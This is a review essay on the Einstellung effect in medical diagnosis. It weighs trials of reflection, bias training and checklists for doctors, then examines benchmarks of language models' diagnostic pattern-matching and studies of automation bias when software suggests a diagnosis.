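Even where deliberate reflection works, doctors have to remember to use it. Kuhn and colleagues randomly assigned 44 general-practice residents to diagnose six cases normally, to reflect on them, or to study completed reflection tables. All diagnosed new cases later that day and again after a week. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, and the explanations they gave in the second test were no more reflective. The researchers had wanted 81 participants, so they could have missed a moderate effect. In *Learning deliberate reflection in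 medical diagnosis*, residents studied the procedure and explained it on video to an imaginary colleague, again with no detectable benefit one to three weeks later. In *Teaching medical students to apply deliberate reflection* (2024), however, students who had learned the procedure did reason more reflectively about later cases.

### Teaching doctors to catch their own biases

Pat Croskerry proposed teaching doctors about specific biases and giving them a countermeasure for each. He called these countermeasures cognitive forcing strategies. For example, a doctor who knows that people tend to stop searching after finding one fracture makes a rule of always looking for a second.

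Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, tested bias training in a study of 191 final-year medical students on a four-week emergency medicine placement at McMaster University. In the first week, 145 of them attended a 90-minute seminar modelled on Croskerry's teaching. The seminar covered the biases of stopping after one diagnosis and of choosing a common disease over a rare one, and students practised spotting both on sample cases. The other 46 had that time for private study.

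The exam at the end of the placement included six relevant cases, each with an X-ray or an electrocardiogram. Two had a second abnormality, two had only one, and two involved a rare disease that looked like a common one.

| | Attended the seminar | Did not attend |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Named a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
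| Identified the rare disease | 45% | 45% |

None of the differences was significant. The second row shows that students in both groups were more likely to name a second diagnosis when there wasn't one than to look for one when there was. Evidently they were willing to keep searching but had trouble telling what was on the image, and a rule about looking further can't help much with that.

The study has several weaknesses. Students weren't randomly assigned, because the first eight groups to arrive had the seminar and the next three did not. The control group was small, so the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more. The effect of a single seminar may also wear off in three weeks, although a smaller pilot study had found no effect immediately after the teaching. The students were also beginners, who may rely less on quick recognition than the doctors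 Croskerry had in mind.

*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, by O'Sullivan and Schofield, reports a randomised trial of a tool that doctors used while working on online cases, so forgetting was not a problem. A 2020 review by Monash Health, an Australian health service, describes what appears to be the same trial and reports that the tool had no measurable effect overall. In interviews, the clinicians' reasoning seemed better when they used the tool, but this was a subjective judgement.

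Other courses have had similar results. *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* reports that they made doctors more aware of biases but did not change error rates in any study that measured them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that doctors could avoid most errors by monitoring their own thinking. It fits better with the Einstellung effect, because if people can't tell when a first idea is influencing them, as the chess players couldn't, they won't know when to act on a warning.

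### Checklists

One kind of checklist, a list of diseases to consider, did not make the family physicians in Kourtidis's experiments more willing to change their diagnosis.

The other kind of checklist tells a doctor what to check in the patient. Mamede and colleagues cite two studies by Sibbald and colleagues in which doctors used such checklists to verify a first diagnosis, and say that accuracy improved substantially. In one of the studies, on examining the heart, doctors who could go back to the case improved, but those who had to reconsider it from memory did not.

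That is what one would expect if doctors either miss findings or remember them in an already interpreted form, as people in the McMaster experiments seemed to. A checklist seems more useful if it prompts the doctor to check the patient again than if it adds diagnoses to a list.

### Teaching what separates similar diseases

If doctors are misled because they lack knowledge, learning the features that distinguish the diseases they confuse should make them harder to mislead. Mamede's group tested this in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* with 91 second-year residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals. The group randomly assigned the residents to spend two hours learning about either diseases that cause jaundice or diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea.

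For each written case, participants gave a diagnosis and filled in a reflection table for it and the alternative diagnoses. They underlined findings that more than one of the diseases could cause, circled those that pointed to only one, and listed the discriminating features. They then compared their tables with ones that four experts had completed, and marked the features they had missed.

A week later, the researchers tried to mislead the residents. Each resident read a case of either hepatitis or inflammatory bowel disease, hidden among unrelated cases. In what seemed to be a separate study, the resident then diagnosed six new cases. Three resembled hepatitis and three resembled inflammatory bowel disease, but none was either disease.

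| Average accuracy (0 to 1) | After a look-alike case | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Cases from the disease group the resident had studied | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Cases from the other disease group | 0.24 | 0.36 |

The paper groups these four scores differently, by whether a resident's training matched the misleading case. Its "non-immunised" residents scored 0.24 after a misleading case and 0.41 without one, and the paper attributes the whole drop to bias. But part of the drop comes from the training, because those residents had studied the diseases tested without a misleading case but not the diseases tested after one. In the table above, the misleading case lowers accuracy by 0.12 on diseases the residents had not studied and by almost nothing on those they had.

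Training therefore improved accuracy by 0.16 after a look-alike case and by 0.05 without one. On this reading, the paper's tests suggest that the overall improvement is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02), but the difference between 0.16 and 0.05 could be (p = 0.17). The trial is good evidence that two hours of such teaching helps doctors diagnose the diseases it covers, but weaker evidence that it specifically protects them from a misleading first idea.

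The design helps to separate knowledge from reflection. All the residents practised the same procedure, so if they had learned a general habit of reflecting, they should have improved equally on both groups of diseases, but they did better on the ones they had studied. However, they had also seen cases of those diseases a week earlier, so the right diagnoses may just have come to mind more easily. Nobody knows how long the benefit lasts, and Mamede's group expect doctors would need repeated sessions.

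A more recent experiment with 68 residents at two Dutch university hospitals provides better evidence that knowledge protects against a misleading detail. The researchers tested the residents' knowledge of discriminating features, then had them diagnose six cases a week later. Each case had one version with a salient distracting finding near the start and one without. Testing knowledge first improves on the 2020 study of 62 residents by Mamede and colleagues, who measured it after the diagnoses.

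When the distracting finding was absent, the more and less knowledgeable halves of the residents performed about equally well. When it was present, the less knowledgeable half was misled more often (p = 0.02). Both halves took longer and felt less confident on the misleading cases, with no difference between them. As in the 2020 study, both seem to have sensed a problem, and knowledge helped to resolve it. The hurried beginners in Al Essa's study, by contrast, had sped up.

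This result partly supports each view. The less knowledgeable residents diagnosed the cases as well as their colleagues until a misleading detail appeared, which fits an Einstellung effect. But how much the detail misled residents depended on what they knew.

*The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (Norman, 2016) concludes from educational research that teaching doctors to recognise biases doesn't reduce errors, while helping them reorganise their knowledge has small but consistent benefits. Norman, the leading critic of bias training, wrote the paper with co-authors including Mamede and Schmidt, who developed deliberate reflection, so they agree on at least these findings.

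Large-scale practice with feedback may be one way to build such knowledge. *Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback* (2026) analysed 12,400 simulated cases completed by 1,066 first- and second-year students at five North American medical schools. With practice, students' scores for justifying their diagnosis rose by 72% and their scores for ordering tests by 40%, and they made fewer misdiagnoses. But the study had no comparison group, and students this early in their training would be improving anyway.

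### A short procedure for doctors

Deliberate reflection takes too long to use on every patient. The trials support a shorter version, but no one has tested these five steps together, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

1. Settle on a first diagnosis, then go back to the patient or the chart before acting on it. The support for this is moderate. The Swiss trial found a small but clear improvement on difficult cases, and the checklist research suggests that going back to the findings is essential.
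2. Name the finding that fits worst, and anything that should be there but isn't. The support for this as a separate step is weak, since physicians who listed contrary findings gained no more than the others. The main reason to include it is that misled doctors often seem to have read the decisive finding and done nothing with it.
3. Name the rival disease that this finding favours, and ask how much more likely the finding is with that disease. The support is moderate but indirect. Doctors who know the discriminating features are harder to mislead, and the versions of reflection with the largest gains included alternatives. One or two rivals are probably enough, because the Dublin students gained nothing from being asked for six.
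4. If the rival is dangerous, test for it even if it remains the less likely diagnosis. This rests on the arithmetic of comparing the harm of a missed disease with the harm of a test, and not on any of these trials.
5. Change the diagnosis only if the findings now favour the rival. The support is moderate. The Dublin students talked themselves out of more correct diagnoses than wrong ones, and the less experienced physicians in Eva's study also abandoned a correct diagnosis more readily.

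For the man with pain in his side, the finding that fits kidney stones least well is his low blood pressure. The alternative diagnosis is a leaking aorta, and the test is an urgent scan. But the doctor won't think of this alternative without knowing that a leaking aorta can cause this kind of pain. A doctor who can't think of any disease that would explain the odd finding should look it up or ask a colleague, ideally without mentioning kidney stones first.

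A doctor also has to decide which patients warrant the extra time that reflection takes. In an editorial on the 2010 experiment, quoted by Reuters Health, Stephen Pauker and John Wong of Tufts Medical Center wrote that reflection "must be applied selectively to be practical", and that nobody had shown how to tell when a shortcut is about to mislead. Doubt isn't a dependable signal, since the misled residents in Rotterdam were as confident as those who were right. It is probably safer to rely on things a doctor can observe, which include a treatment that isn't working, a diagnosis that came from someone else, or another possible disease that could kill the patient quickly.

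## Do language models show the effect?

The two-part test is hard to run on a single doctor, because doctors remember a case they have already diagnosed. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can start each case with no memory of the last one. Researchers can describe a patient to it, change one finding and ask again, and repeat this for thousands of patients.

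Few tests of language models remove the familiar answer to see whether the model then finds the right one. Many also present the whole case at once, so the model never has to form a first diagnosis before reading more findings. The tests that reveal findings gradually are mostly from 2026, and their results vary considerably between models.

### Why a model might favour the familiar answer

During training, a model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a passage. The training program then adjusts the model to make the actual next word more probable. After training on enough text, the model gives a high probability to whatever usually follows words like the ones it has just read. When a medical text describes a drowsy patient on warfarin, a drug that prevents clotting, the next sentences often mention bleeding in the brain and an urgent scan.

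Kim, Podlasek and colleagues argue that this training leads models to match familiar patterns in cases that call for deduction (*Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning*, 2025). On this account, the training text has the same effect as Luchins's practice problems.

Favouring the common continuation is often reasonable, since many drowsy patients on warfarin do need a scan. Doctors reason in much the same way when they start from how common each disease is. The tendency causes errors when an unusual detail should change the answer but the model gives it too little weight. Newer "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before answering, which gives an overlooked detail another chance to affect the result. Only experiments can show how strong the tendency is in a particular model.

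### A patient with no brain

Kim and colleagues wrote mARC, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions in which a familiar cue suggests a standard response but another detail makes that response wrong. They kept a question only if at least two of three physicians thought a new medical graduate could reasonably answer it.

One question describes a lethargic 40-year-old with the fictional "Nobrain syndrome", who has no brain, eyes or limbs and is on life support. He takes warfarin and aspirin, which both make bleeding more likely, and a recording of his brain's electrical activity lacks the normal rhythm. The options are to scan for a bleed, scan for a stroke, repeat the recording, reverse the warfarin or obtain more of his history. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose to reverse the warfarin, on the grounds that the abnormal recording might mean bleeding in the brain. But the patient has no brain, so it can't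 be bleeding, and the correct answer is to obtain more history.

The best models in this first round were Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 50%, and OpenAI's o1, with 48%. Five physicians averaged 66%. Kim and colleagues also asked the models each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and used the consistency of the answers to measure confidence. By that measure the models were overconfident, especially the smaller ones.

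These scores don't establish an Einstellung effect. Kim and colleagues did not ask GPT-4o about a patient with no brain who wasn't taking warfarin. If it had got that wrong too, the warfarin would not explain its error. The questions are also deliberately odd, and Kim and colleagues accept that doctors are unlikely to meet such patients. Part of the difficulty may be deciding how literally to take the questions, which could explain why the physicians got a third wrong.

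The same group later repeated the test with newer models in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75%. Its lead over the physicians could be due to chance, because their average is based on only five people (95% confidence interval 55 to 75%). Three other reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, did about as well as the physicians, while models that answer without intermediate steps still did poorly. In one question, a boy has no left arm and has lost part of his right. The older o1 had proposed measuring his blood pressure on his forehead with a special cuff it made up, but GPT-5.1 avoided this mistake.

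Whatever caused the low scores in 2024, the best models had largely overcome it within about a year. However, Kim and colleagues had put the questions online, so some of the improvement may have come from later models being trained on them.

Shidara and colleagues suggest that the best models may be less prone to the Einstellung effect than doctors. On the 20 questions that at least three of the five physicians got wrong, the physicians averaged 36%, while Claude 4.1 Opus was reliably right on 55% and reliably wrong on 25%.

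This comparison is unfair to the physicians. If at least three of five people fail every question in a set, their average on it can't exceed 40%. Claude faced no such limit, because its mistakes weren't used to choose the questions. The physicians would probably do better than Claude on the 20 questions that Claude most often missed. A fair comparison would use one group of physicians to choose the questions and a different group to answer them.

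### Taking away the expected option

Another way to test for pattern matching is to alter exam questions that models already answer well. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took questions modelled on the American medical licensing exam and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". One question described a newborn with an inward-turning foot, which usually corrects itself. The new option replaced the original correct answer, which was to reassure the parents.

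*Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* (Dolan, 2025) reports that all six models did worse on the 68 altered questions. Scores fell by about 9 to 16% for two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, compared with over 25% for GPT-4o, over 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and nearly 40% for Llama 3.3 70B.

The result fits the idea that models look for a familiar answer, and the reasoning models were again less affected. But the change also makes the questions harder for anyone, because a test-taker who could have simply recognised "reassurance" now has to rule out every other option. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how far doctors' scores fall on the same questions.

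Multiple-choice scores can also be too high. In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) had language models write textbooks and exam questions about an organ that doesn't exist, the Glianorex. Other models averaged 64% on the exam without having seen the textbooks, while physicians averaged 27%. The models couldn't have known the answers, so they must have picked up clues in how the questions and options were worded. This skill could account for part of a model's mARC score, but it would be of no use with a patient.

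### How MedEinst pairs its cases

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test built to measure the Einstellung effect in medical diagnosis. The test has 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. Each pair consists of a control and a "trap", which is the same case with the decisive findings changed so that a different disease is correct. The model has to name the disease without a list of options.

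The cases come from DDXPlus, a large collection of computer-generated patients that gives a probability for each possible diagnosis. Chen and colleagues made each pair in four steps.

1. They chose a patient whose correct diagnosis and strongest rival had almost the same probability, less than half a percentage point apart.
2. A language model turned the patient's list of findings into a description in the first person.
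3. A language model found the details that favoured the correct diagnosis over its rival and replaced them with details typical of the rival.
4. Three models judged whether the new version really pointed to the rival. The pair went into the test if at least two agreed.

In one control case, a 22-year-old man has sudden, knife-like chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and low blood oxygen. He and someone in his family have each had a collapsed lung before, and the correct diagnosis is another collapsed lung. The trap version replaces his earlier collapsed lung with a blood clot in a deep vein and keeps everything else the same, including the family history. The correct diagnosis is then a clot in the lung.

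The main measure is the bias trap rate, the share of correctly diagnosed controls for which the model gives the same diagnosis again on the trap:

bias trap rate = (control right, old diagnosis repeated on the trap) ÷ (control right)

The published percentages imply that GPT-5 diagnosed about 2,923 of the 5,383 controls correctly and that, on the matching traps, it repeated the old diagnosis 1,516 times, gave the new correct one 849 times and named a third disease 558 times. Its bias trap rate is therefore 1,516 ÷ 2,923, or 52%.

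### Are stronger models blinder?

Chen and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more prone to the effect, which they call "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness". GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got the most controls right of the models tested, but both had bias trap rates above 50%, higher than those of some weaker models.

A model can have a lower bias trap rate without solving more traps, because it can name a third disease instead. The next table uses the published figures to separate these outcomes. Its last three columns cover only pairs in which the model got the control right.

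| Model | Controls right | Repeated the old diagnosis | Solved the trap | Named a third disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 43% | 29% | 27% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45% | 66% | 16% | 18% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 15% | 37% | 21% | 42% |

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much smaller Qwen3-32B all solved about 29% of the traps. GPT-5 repeated the old diagnosis more often only because it named fewer third diseases. Lingshu-7B had the lowest bias trap rate in the table, but it solved fewer traps than GPT-5. Its most common response to a trap was a third disease, which was wrong for both versions of the case. Gemini 2.5 Pro fits the claim, since it did well on the controls and badly on the traps. But Baichuan-M2-32B, a smaller medical model that got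 fewer controls right than either Gemini or GPT-5, had the worst bias trap rate. On these figures, doing well on the controls made little consistent difference to solving the traps.

"Blindness" also describes most of the errors poorly. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the written reasoning behind three models' mistakes, and human experts checked a sample. In about 35% of GPT-5's own errors, the reasoning never mentioned the decisive finding. In the rest, it mentioned the finding but analyzed it too little or explained it away. This resembles the results from residents and radiologists, who often looked at the decisive evidence and still made errors. The comparison is loose because a model's written reasoning may leave out things that affected its answer.

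### Near-tied cases and model judges

The choice of near-tied patients makes the bias trap rate hard to interpret. Suppose a model can't tell the two diseases apart and picks one at random each time. It will get half the controls right and then repeat that answer on half of the matching traps. Its bias trap rate will be 50%, even though no earlier idea has influenced it.

GPT-5's 54% on controls and 52% on traps look similar to the results of picking randomly between the two diseases. But random picking would have solved half of the traps, and GPT-5 solved only 29%. When it answered a trap with one of the two diseases, it chose the old one 64% of the time.

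So something drew GPT-5 towards the old diagnosis, but it may have been a fixed tendency to choose one disease over the other. A model that always chose a collapsed lung over a clot would get the young man's control right and his trap wrong. It would fail the control in pairs where the clot was the control's correct answer, but the bias trap rate leaves those pairs out. The rate would therefore count only the pairs in which the model's tendency happened to match the control's answer.

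A correct answer on the control shows that the model can recognise a collapsed lung, but not that it would connect a past clot in a vein with a new one in the lung, as the trap requires. In the chess experiment, the players found the other mate once the bishop was moved and the familiar mate no longer worked. The equivalent here would be to remove the family history of a collapsed lung and see whether the model then diagnoses the clot. Without that step, we can't tell how much of the bias trap rate is due to the Einstellung effect and how much to missing knowledge.

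Chen and colleagues also tested the three models that had judged the pairs, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. This probably didn't lower their scores, since a pair was more likely to be kept if they accepted its answer. Yet they failed many traps that at least two of them had approved. They may have been able to recognise the right diagnosis but not produce it, like Alter with the aspirin overdose, or they may have tended to approve whatever diagnosis came with the case. Asking them to judge the old diagnosis as well would have helped to decide between these explanations.

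Chen and colleagues had four experienced physicians check 1,500 of the pairs, and 96% met all the criteria, so most of the traps are probably sound. But the physicians only reviewed the cases, and the comparison of scores includes only models. If doctors also repeated the old answer half the time when diagnosing the same near-tied patients, the models' results would be much less alarming.

### A remedy that resembles deliberate reflection

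Chen and colleagues also propose a remedy, a program called ECR-Agent that takes a model through a fixed procedure. The model first lists five likely diagnoses. Separately, it summarises the patient's findings without reference to any diagnosis, and marks each one as present, absent or not mentioned. The program then searches medical databases for findings that would tell the candidates apart. Each candidate *d* receives a score,

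*S*(*d*) = *w*₁ × matches − *w*₂ × conflicts − *w*₃ × expected findings that are missing

where the *w*s are weights. The model sees the scores, along with similar cases from a stored collection, and makes the final diagnosis. Apart from the database search and the stored cases, this is close to deliberate reflection, with its lists of findings for, against and missing.

The stored collection comes from 853 practice cases. When the model got one of these wrong, GPT-5 gave it feedback and the model tried again, up to three times. The program kept the reasoning that led to correct answers.

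| Qwen3-32B | Controls right | Repeated the old diagnosis | Solved the trap, given a correct control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 40% | 43% | 29% |
| With the procedure | 55% | 38% | 36% |
| With the procedure and practice cases | 69% | 34% | 35% |

The procedure alone helped with both the controls and the traps. Adding the practice cases made the model much better at the controls but didn't raise the share of traps it solved. The bias trap rate fell again only because the model named a third disease more often. Even with both the procedure and the practice cases, the model failed about two thirds of the traps. MDAgent, an existing program in which several copies of a model debate the case, also solved 35% of the traps whose controls it got right, although it got only 30% of the controls right.

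The comparison with other models favors ECR-Agent, since its practice cases came from the same collection of computer-generated patients as the test cases and covered the same diseases. Its reasoning could also be faulty even when its answer was right. For the young man with chest pain, it treated the old clot in his vein as ruling out a collapsed lung. An old clot makes a new one more likely but doesn't reduce the chance of a collapsed lung.

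### When the findings arrive in stages

Both mARC and MedEinst give the model every finding before it begins to answer. A poor score may show that a familiar pattern outweighed a decisive detail, which is part of the Einstellung effect. But it is weak evidence of whether the model would keep a diagnosis made from the opening facts when later findings contradict it, because testing that requires presenting the findings in stages.

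Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, divided 1,035 written cases into parts and showed the parts in order to 11 models. In one condition, they gave the model the question and answer options at the start and told it to wait until it had enough information, but it could answer at any point and change its answer later. In the other, they gave the question only after the last part, so the model could not answer early. The table shows accuracy on the 600 cases from one exam collection.

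| Model | Whole case at once | In stages, question last | Question first: initial answer | Question first: final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% | 91.2% | 87.7% | 93.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 95.0% | 76.5% | 94.8% |
| o4-mini | 95.3% | 94.8% | 76.3% | 93.6% |
| Med42-v2-70B (medical) | 86.3% | 79.0% | 38.5% | 68.3% |
| Med42-v2-8B (medical) | 72.5% | 62.5% | 38.7% | 48.9% |

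The useful test for the Einstellung effect is to compare the final answers in the two staged conditions, because the model reads the same findings in the same order in both but can commit to an early answer in only one. Fang and colleagues emphasise how inaccurate the initial answers were, but anyone who answers after reading a third of a case will be wrong more often, so that inaccuracy alone is not a sign of bias.

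For the three general models, the early answer did little or no lasting harm. GPT-5-mini changed 20% of its answers from wrong to right and fewer than 2% from right to wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6's final score was slightly higher with the question first, but that score excludes the 22% of cases it left unanswered. The two medical models' final scores were 11 and 14 points lower when they could answer early, which is what an Einstellung effect would produce. Med42-v2-70B answered almost every case after seeing only the question and options, with no information about the patient, so its first diagnosis was little more than a guess. That guess still seems to have influenced its final diagnosis.

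Laboratory results also prompted early answers. Fang and colleagues varied where these results appeared in 249 cases. When GPT-5-mini received them near the start, it immediately gave its first answer in 88% of cases where the disease is usually diagnosed from such results, which may be sensible. But it also did so in 46% of the other cases, where it made many more mistakes.

Results on harder cases are less reassuring. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues tested 32 models on 20 complex blood cancer cases in three rounds. In each round, the model had to request test results before giving a diagnosis. Of 323 diagnoses that were not fully correct in the first round, 212 (66%) were still not fully correct in the third, which Braitsch and colleagues call pronounced anchoring.

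Much of the apparent effect may arise because the standard for a correct answer rose with each round. Early on, a model could earn full marks for naming a type of leukaemia, but later it also had to give the genetic subtype. About half of the diagnoses that began fully correct were no longer so by the end, mostly because the model kept the right disease but left out the subtype. Completely wrong diagnoses fell from 17% to 12%. The models also requested only about a quarter of the available results in the last round, down from 57% in the first, so they often lacked the result that would have completed the diagnosis.

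Whether an early error lasts seems to depend heavily on the model, as in the tests by Fang and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its faulty first diagnoses and Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. These samples are small, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The ranking of models is similar on psychiatric cases. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) reports that models were less accurate when they received information in sequence, and that their premature diagnoses were wrong more often. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were less affected than smaller models, but no model fully recovered the lost accuracy.

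### The same patient with a different opening

*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the opening of an interview steers a recent model. The researchers created 195 simulated patients who each had two equally severe diseases. A model playing the doctor interviewed every patient twice, asking up to 20 questions each time. One interview opened with three findings from one disease, and the other opened with three from the other disease. Nothing else about the patient changed. In the instructions, the researchers warned the model that there might be more than one disease and told it not to stop after finding the first.

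| Final answer included | GPT-5.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both diseases | 17% | 24% |
| Only the disease that opened the interview | 47% | 33% |
| Only the other disease | 15% | 17% |
| Neither | 21% | 26% |

GPT-5.6 named a disease 65% of the time when the interview opened with that disease's findings and 32% of the time when it didn't. Missing knowledge can't explain the gap, because each disease was tested both ways in the same patient. Google's Gemma-4 showed a smaller gap, 58% versus 41%.

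The opening gave the model three facts about one disease and none specific to the other, so some gap was to be expected, but a good interviewer would close it by asking about other things. In a related analysis of four models, including Gemma-4, Kesmen and colleagues had a fresh copy of a model read the conversation after each question and list the diagnoses that the answers supported. The opening disease first appeared on this list after a median of four questions and the other disease after eleven. In 46% of the interviews, the other disease had not appeared by the time the questioning stopped. The fresh copy had made no earlier diagnosis that could bias its list, so this was most likely because the interviewer's questions had stayed close to the opening. Elstein and his colleagues described the same habit in physicians.

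GPT-5.6 usually stopped after about seven questions, but when the researchers made it continue to 20, it mostly added wrong diagnoses, so stopping too soon was not the main problem. Better hints in the opening findings helped more. In another set of patients, where two of the three opening findings could come from either disease, GPT-5.6 named the second disease in 51% of interviews, up from 37%, but it didn't reliably name both diseases more often.

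The patients in these experiments had both diseases, so GPT-5.6's error was missing a second diagnosis rather than sticking to a wrong one. A radiologist makes a similar error by reporting a nodule and missing a second abnormality. Because the patients were simulated and their diseases were paired by design, the percentages don't predict how often the model would miss a second disease in a clinic.

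### A false clue near the start

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, planted evidence for a wrong diagnosis. Their test has 1,050 cases drawn from published case reports, with about 26 findings each and ten possible diagnoses. The model receives one finding at a time and must either wait or give a final answer. Feng and colleagues kept only cases where three other models agreed on the point at which the findings were enough to exclude every alternative.

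For 318 of the cases, the researchers wrote a strong and a weak clue to the same wrong disease, similar in form, and inserted one or the other. When the clue came early, final accuracy was up to 26.7 percentage points lower with the strong clue than with the weak one. The model still gave the wrong disease a higher probability after it had received all the original findings. This design comes closer to the two-part test than mARC or MedEinst does, because the weak clue shows how the model performs when little points to the wrong disease.

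Some of the loss may not be error. A strong clue is evidence, and a doctor using likelihood ratios would also become less sure of the right diagnosis after seeing one. The three models had judged the findings sufficient without the clue, but those findings may not have been enough once the clue was added. Answers were also final, so a model that answered right after the clue could not correct its mistake, as GPT-5-mini usually did when given the chance.

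Feng and colleagues also shuffled the findings that came before the point of sufficiency, which changed the outcome in 29 to 53% of comparisons, depending on the model. Some of that is probably general instability, since inserting a repeated finding instead of an irrelevant sentence changed a model's next response in 5 to 34% of comparisons. When a model waited for sufficient evidence under both orders, it gave the ten diagnoses nearly the same probabilities each time. The order therefore seems to have affected when the models committed to a diagnosis more than how they interpreted the evidence once they had it all.

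The nine models came from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi families, so the results may not hold for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Most of the nine could evidently use the evidence once they had it, but they answered at the wrong time. Those that were still waiting when the evidence became sufficient gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 70 to 86%. The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, answered before the evidence was sufficient in 99% of cases. Larger and newer models did so less often, but they frequently kept waiting after the evidence was sufficient, or never answered. Letting the models reason at length made early answers far more common. In this "thinking" mode, seven models answered too soon in 94% or more of cases, and the accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B, one of the newest, fell from 73% to 37%. Reasoning models had done better than the others on mARC, but there they saw the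 whole question at once.

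## What happens when software names a diagnosis first?

Doctors who use diagnostic software usually still make the final decision. If the software suggests a diagnosis before they have formed an opinion, it can remind them of a disease they would have missed, or it can fix their attention on the wrong disease and keep them from finding the right one. Trials have found both benefit and harm, depending largely on whether the software was right.

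### A list before the first question

Most diagnostic programs have given their advice late, after the doctor has examined the patient and typed in the findings. This only works if doctors realise they need help, and in one trial of a program called Isabel, junior doctors looked at its advice only about 2% of the time. The findings doctors type in may also reflect the diagnosis they already have in mind. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) cite Luchins for a further risk, that a doctor who has settled on one explanation becomes less open to others. They propose giving the suggestions before the doctor starts asking questions.

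To test this, they recruited 297 family physicians in England, who each diagnosed nine simulated patients over the internet. The patients had chest pain, abdominal pain or shortness of breath, and a more common disease than the one they had could always explain some of their symptoms. One patient, for example, had ovarian cancer that resembled irritable bowel syndrome. The physicians read a short introduction and then asked for further findings.

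One group had no help. A second saw a list of possible diagnoses, 17 on average, before asking any questions. A third gave a diagnosis first, then saw a list of the diseases their questions had not yet ruled out. The third group could then ask more questions and change their answer.

| | Correct diagnoses | Odds ratio compared with no list (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 63% | – |
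| List before any questions | 69% | 1.31 (1.03 to 1.66) |
| List after a first diagnosis | 65% | 1.10 (0.88 to 1.37) |

The early list produced about one extra correct diagnosis for every 17 patients, and the researchers detected no difference in how much information the physicians asked for. The late list, like the lists in Kourtidis's experiments, made no clear difference. These results fit the idea that a first diagnosis makes doctors less open to alternatives, but they don't establish that early help is better than late help. The early and late groups differed by only four points, and the researchers compared each with the unaided group, not with each other.

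The group then built an early list of possible diagnoses into physicians' record system and tested it with actors as patients. Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, report that 34 London physicians saw six patients without the list and, on a later day, six others with it. Correct diagnoses rose from 101 (49.5%) to 119 (58.3%) out of 204. With the list, physicians did not order significantly more tests or take significantly longer.

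The session with the list always came second, so practice may explain some of the gain. The researchers found no statistically significant improvement within sessions, but their estimates were imprecise. Their best estimate for the first session was that the odds of a correct diagnosis rose by 10% with each patient. If that had continued, practice on six patients would have raised the odds by 77% (1.10⁶ = 1.77), more than the 41% they attributed to the list. The 2014 trial doesn't have this problem, because it randomly assigned physicians to see a list or not.

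In the 2014 trial, however, the correct diagnosis was always on the list. The list was also long and in random order, so it did not favour any one disease. These results support showing doctors a complete set of possibilities early, but we can learn little from them about a program that suggests a single diagnosis, which may be wrong.

### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is accepting a machine's wrong advice over one's own correct judgement or over contrary evidence. Researchers measure it by planting errors in the advice. Qazi and colleagues did this in 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each.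 Half had access to the original recommendations, and the other half had access to a set with errors planted in three of the six.

The physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases. Those given some wrong advice averaged 73.3%, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they include the three cases in which everyone had sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group must have averaged about 62% on the other three, a loss of 23 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was probably larger.

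No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show how much worse wrong advice is than no advice. The two-part test for an Einstellung effect requires that comparison.

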